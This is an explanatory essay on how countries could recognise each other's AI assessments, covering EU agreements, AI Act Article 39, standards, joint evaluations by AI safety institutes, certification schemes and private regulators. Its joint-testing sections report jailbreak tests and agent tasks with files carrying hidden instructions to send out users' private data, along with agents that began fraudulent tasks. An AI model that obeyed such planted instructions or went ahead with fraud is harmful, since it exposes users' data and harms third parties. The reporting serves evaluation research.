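Suppose a Brazilian laboratory finds that the software rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men, a gap of four percentage points. Germany could accept this measurement and still apply its own limit. If Germany allowed a gap of five points and Brazil allowed only three, the software would be legal in Germany and illegal in Brazil, even though both countries relied on the same test.

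Countries can also accept a foreign verdict on whether a product meets the rules:

| What the receiving country accepts | Whose rules apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign body's finding that a product meets the receiving country's rules | The receiving country's | Japanese radio equipment in the EU |
| A foreign authority's finding that a product meets a shared rule | Both countries' | Headlamps under the 1958 Agreement |
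| A product because it is legal elsewhere | The other country's | Cassis de Dijon |

The first kind is the most realistic for AI, because governments can share the work of testing without agreeing on what a system may do. As with vehicles, they would still need to trust the tester, know which version of the software it tested and agree on who acts when an approved product turns out to be faulty.

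### The EU's agreements for other products

The EU has recognition agreements with several countries, including Japan, the United States, Australia and Switzerland. Under the agreement with Japan, a laboratory the Japanese government has designated can test a radio against EU rules, and the EU accepts the laboratory's certificate. Japan keeps its own rules for radios sold in Japan.

Inspections of medicine factories are a closer parallel to AI, because inspectors have to judge a company's processes. The EU and the United States included these inspections in a 1998 agreement but didn't begin relying on each other's inspectors until 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration assessed the authorities of the EU's 28 member states one by one and finished in July 2019.

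Recognition can also lapse when the rules change. Swiss medical device makers lost easy access to the EU market in May 2021 because new EU rules took effect before the two sides had updated their agreement. An agreement on AI would probably need frequent updates, since the EU amended the AI Act only two years after adopting it.

### Foreign assessors under the AI Act

Article 39 of the AI Act lets assessment bodies outside the EU do the work of "notified bodies", the organizations that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. The EU must have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Recital 127, in the Act's preamble, links this provision to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization.

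Article 39 has applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the EU doesn't appear to have concluded an agreement that would put it to use.

Even with an agreement, Article 39 would affect few products. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the company assesses its own system, so there is no outside assessment for a Brazilian laboratory to take over. The main exceptions are some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need independent assessment under other EU laws. Developers of general-purpose models don't need a notified body, so Article 39 wouldn't affect most chatbots.

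### Standards for the assessors to apply

An assessor in Canada or Japan would also need to know what counts as a pass. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify how accurate or robust. Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to supply this detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding part of the Act.

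EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to reach this stage. The Commission announced its listing on October 19, 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard helps an assessor judge how a company organizes its work, but the assessor also needs standards for judging the system itself.

Existing frameworks can't fill the gap. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify software that recognizes emotions in faces, taken from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organization, and examined two of its six areas, reliability and fairness. The original system lacked the data on race and age needed to check its fairness, so they rebuilt and improved it. The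 new version met the criteria in both areas.

This process improved the software but didn't establish that it complied with the AI Act, because Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finished the law. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within a company, doesn't establish compliance either. Autischer and colleagues note that it covers the organization rather than the individual system.

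Other countries also have an interest in who writes the European standards. A limit on how often software may wrongly reject job applicants is partly a political choice, even when it appears in a technical document. In November 2026, the EU's ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

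### Joint tests in ten languages

Government institutes have begun testing models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second joint exercise, held around early 2025. Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

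The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). The institutes translated these prompts, but for some languages they translated only part of the set. A third AI model assessed whether each answer was acceptable, and people then checked the results.

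People found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. Scores in the other languages were generally somewhat lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Kenya would therefore learn fairly little from a British test in English about how easily its own citizens could get around a model's safeguards.

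The choice of judge also changed the scores. The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Japan's institute published a detailed comparison for 400 Japanese answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| How many of these the AI judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Share acceptable according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
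| Share acceptable according to the AI judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

If the pass mark were 85%, Model 1 would pass in a country that relied on the AI judge and fail in one that relied on people. The real disagreement may be larger, because the people could see the AI's verdicts before giving their own.

Human graders also disagreed with one another. When asked how a rogue agent in a digital war had learned to disable copyright enforcement, the model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French grader thought they contained enough detail for someone to act on. But when an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, the answers themselves differed more than 80% of the time.

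Some differences came from the law. A Canadian grader noticed that prompts about misusing T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* didn't work as a test of copyright violations, because Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. Canada and Britain could therefore agree on what a chatbot had written and still have to judge it differently.

The institutes also had unequal roles. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, and Japan and Australia ran some of their own. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but it didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. Kenya helped with another country's evaluation, which falls short of being able to check one before accepting it.

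### Joint tests of AI agents

The third exercise covered agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send someone the user's private data.

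| | Lowest language | Highest language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behavior, model A | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Safe behavior, model B | 14% | 35% | 23% |
| Disagreement with people, first AI judge | 15% | 36% | Not given |
| Disagreement with people, second AI judge | 23% | 41% | Not given |

With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. Each result also came from a single run.

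Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. When an agent began a fraudulent task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure because the agent had already started, while some AI judges passed it because the fraud was incomplete. People also disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Translation caused failures unrelated to safety. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, the tool could stop working. A low score in Telugu might then partly reflect a translation mistake.

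In a separate part of the exercise, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking skills of two other models. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and varied settings such as the wording of the instructions. The wording made no significant difference, but the choice of task set made a large one. On one set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other model did so on 57%.

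Countries would therefore have to agree on how to count attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, an authority that averages single attempts will report about 20%. One that checks for at least one success in ten attempts will report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The second figure matters more for hacking, since an attacker can keep trying.

The scores from these exercises are of little use for judging today's models, which are much more capable, and the institutes cared more about the methods than the scores. The exercises suggest that countries may not get comparable results from the same test unless they also agree on translations, graders and the number of attempts.

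### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed checking how well each country oversees AI, so that others don't have to examine every company. Their system would work like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. A new International AI Organization checks whether each country has adopted and enforces them, and certifies those that do.
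3. Each certified country regulates its own companies.
4. Participating countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those countries.

Suppose a Japanese carmaker buys driving software from an uncertified country. If participating countries then refused its cars, the carmaker would have a strong reason to change suppliers. The software company's government would have a reason to improve its oversight, much as exporters had a reason to meet California's emissions limits.

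The ban would be hard to apply to AI that leaves no trace in the product. Customs officers can't tell whether a toy factory used an uncertified chatbot to write the software for its machines. Governments could limit the ban to products that contain an AI system, but this would miss many of the ways companies use AI.

The proposal draws on international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. The United States, for example, restricts airlines from countries whose oversight falls short of international safety standards. Shipowners can avoid strict oversight by registering their vessels in lenient countries, so ports inspect foreign ships themselves. Countries that import AI could also test a sample of certified products rather than rely completely on the certificate.

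A government might also be too lenient with its own leading AI company. Certification discourages this because all of the country's companies would suffer if the country lost its certificate. But such a severe penalty is hard to use against a large country. Other governments would be unlikely to ban every American product containing AI because a US regulator had been too lenient with one company. Smaller penalties, such as extra testing of that company's products, would be more credible.

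Poorer countries could have the opposite problem and lose trade because they lack qualified staff. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, an organization based in China, assessed 24 countries. Most had relatively good institutions but were weaker at evaluating AI and verifying compliance. The report recommends sharing tools and methods with more countries, which would have to happen before certification could be fair.

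The approach suits minimum safety standards better than rules about what a chatbot may say, because two certified countries could both supervise dangerous models well and still disagree about political speech.

### Licensing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that companies buy regulation from private firms that governments license. They first published the idea in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which such firms could end up regulating.

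They argue that legislatures can't easily turn their goals into technical requirements for AI, and that leaving those requirements to industry lets people who don't answer to voters make political choices. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving it. A regulator has to show that its methods work before it gets a license, and the government audits it afterwards. Licensed regulators can set requirements, monitor companies and penalize violations. For example, a bank's regulator might build software that automatically samples the bank's transactions.

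A private regulator could hold licenses in several countries. In the recruitment example, a regulator licensed in both Germany and Brazil could measure the four-point gap once and check it against each country's limit. Governments could go further and accept tests by a regulator licensed only in another country.

As with vehicle approvals, companies could choose the easiest regulator. A private regulator also depends on its customers for income, so it has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold risky securities paid the agencies to rate them.

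Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits and rules on competition to keep regulators honest. This should work reasonably well for fraud, because a government can count fraudulent transactions and compare regulators. It works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a serious harm occurs once in ten million conversations. A regulator overseeing one million conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing none. One that allows twice as much harm still has an 82% chance, so the government could hardly tell from their records which regulator allows more harm.

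Another remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own regulators. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Governments could assign private AI regulators in the same way, but this would weaken the competition for customers that is supposed to make those regulators innovate.

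If Germany accepted any regulator licensed in Brazil, a company could look for the most lenient license as well as the most lenient regulator. Faveri and colleagues list avoiding this kind of "venue shopping" as one purpose of making countries' rules more consistent. Germany could instead require its own license and accept only the Brazilian test data. The company would save less, but Germany could withdraw the license if the regulator did poor work.

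Both proposals also need governments with enough expertise to audit private companies that say they can evaluate AI models. A government that can't evaluate a model itself will probably struggle to do this.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

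- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim comes closest to mutual recognition, but the announcement doesn't specify who would choose the experts, who would pay them or what would happen if a model failed. It also doesn't commit any country to accepting another's results.

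Two other steps may have more practical effect. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that can't test advanced models themselves. Those governments would depend on British tests, much as Australia depends on other countries' vehicle approvals. Kenya's experience suggests that they should ask for a say in what the institute tests and the means to repeat some of its work.

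The institute's access to models still depends partly on companies' goodwill, since Burnham has asked AI companies to cooperate and offered to help them with independent evaluation. Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could make it easier to write a law that fits the agreement, but meanwhile Britain is asking other countries to support checks that it hasn't put into a dedicated law itself.

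Burnham wants major safeguards in place before the Manchester summit in November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that the timetable will hold. The Greek news site Enikos, reporting on a Politico story, also mentions American reservations, China's ambitions and pressure from technology companies. Countries could agree much more easily on a broad statement that humans must stay in control than on a shared test, but the statement would give them no common way to check whether a particular model complied.
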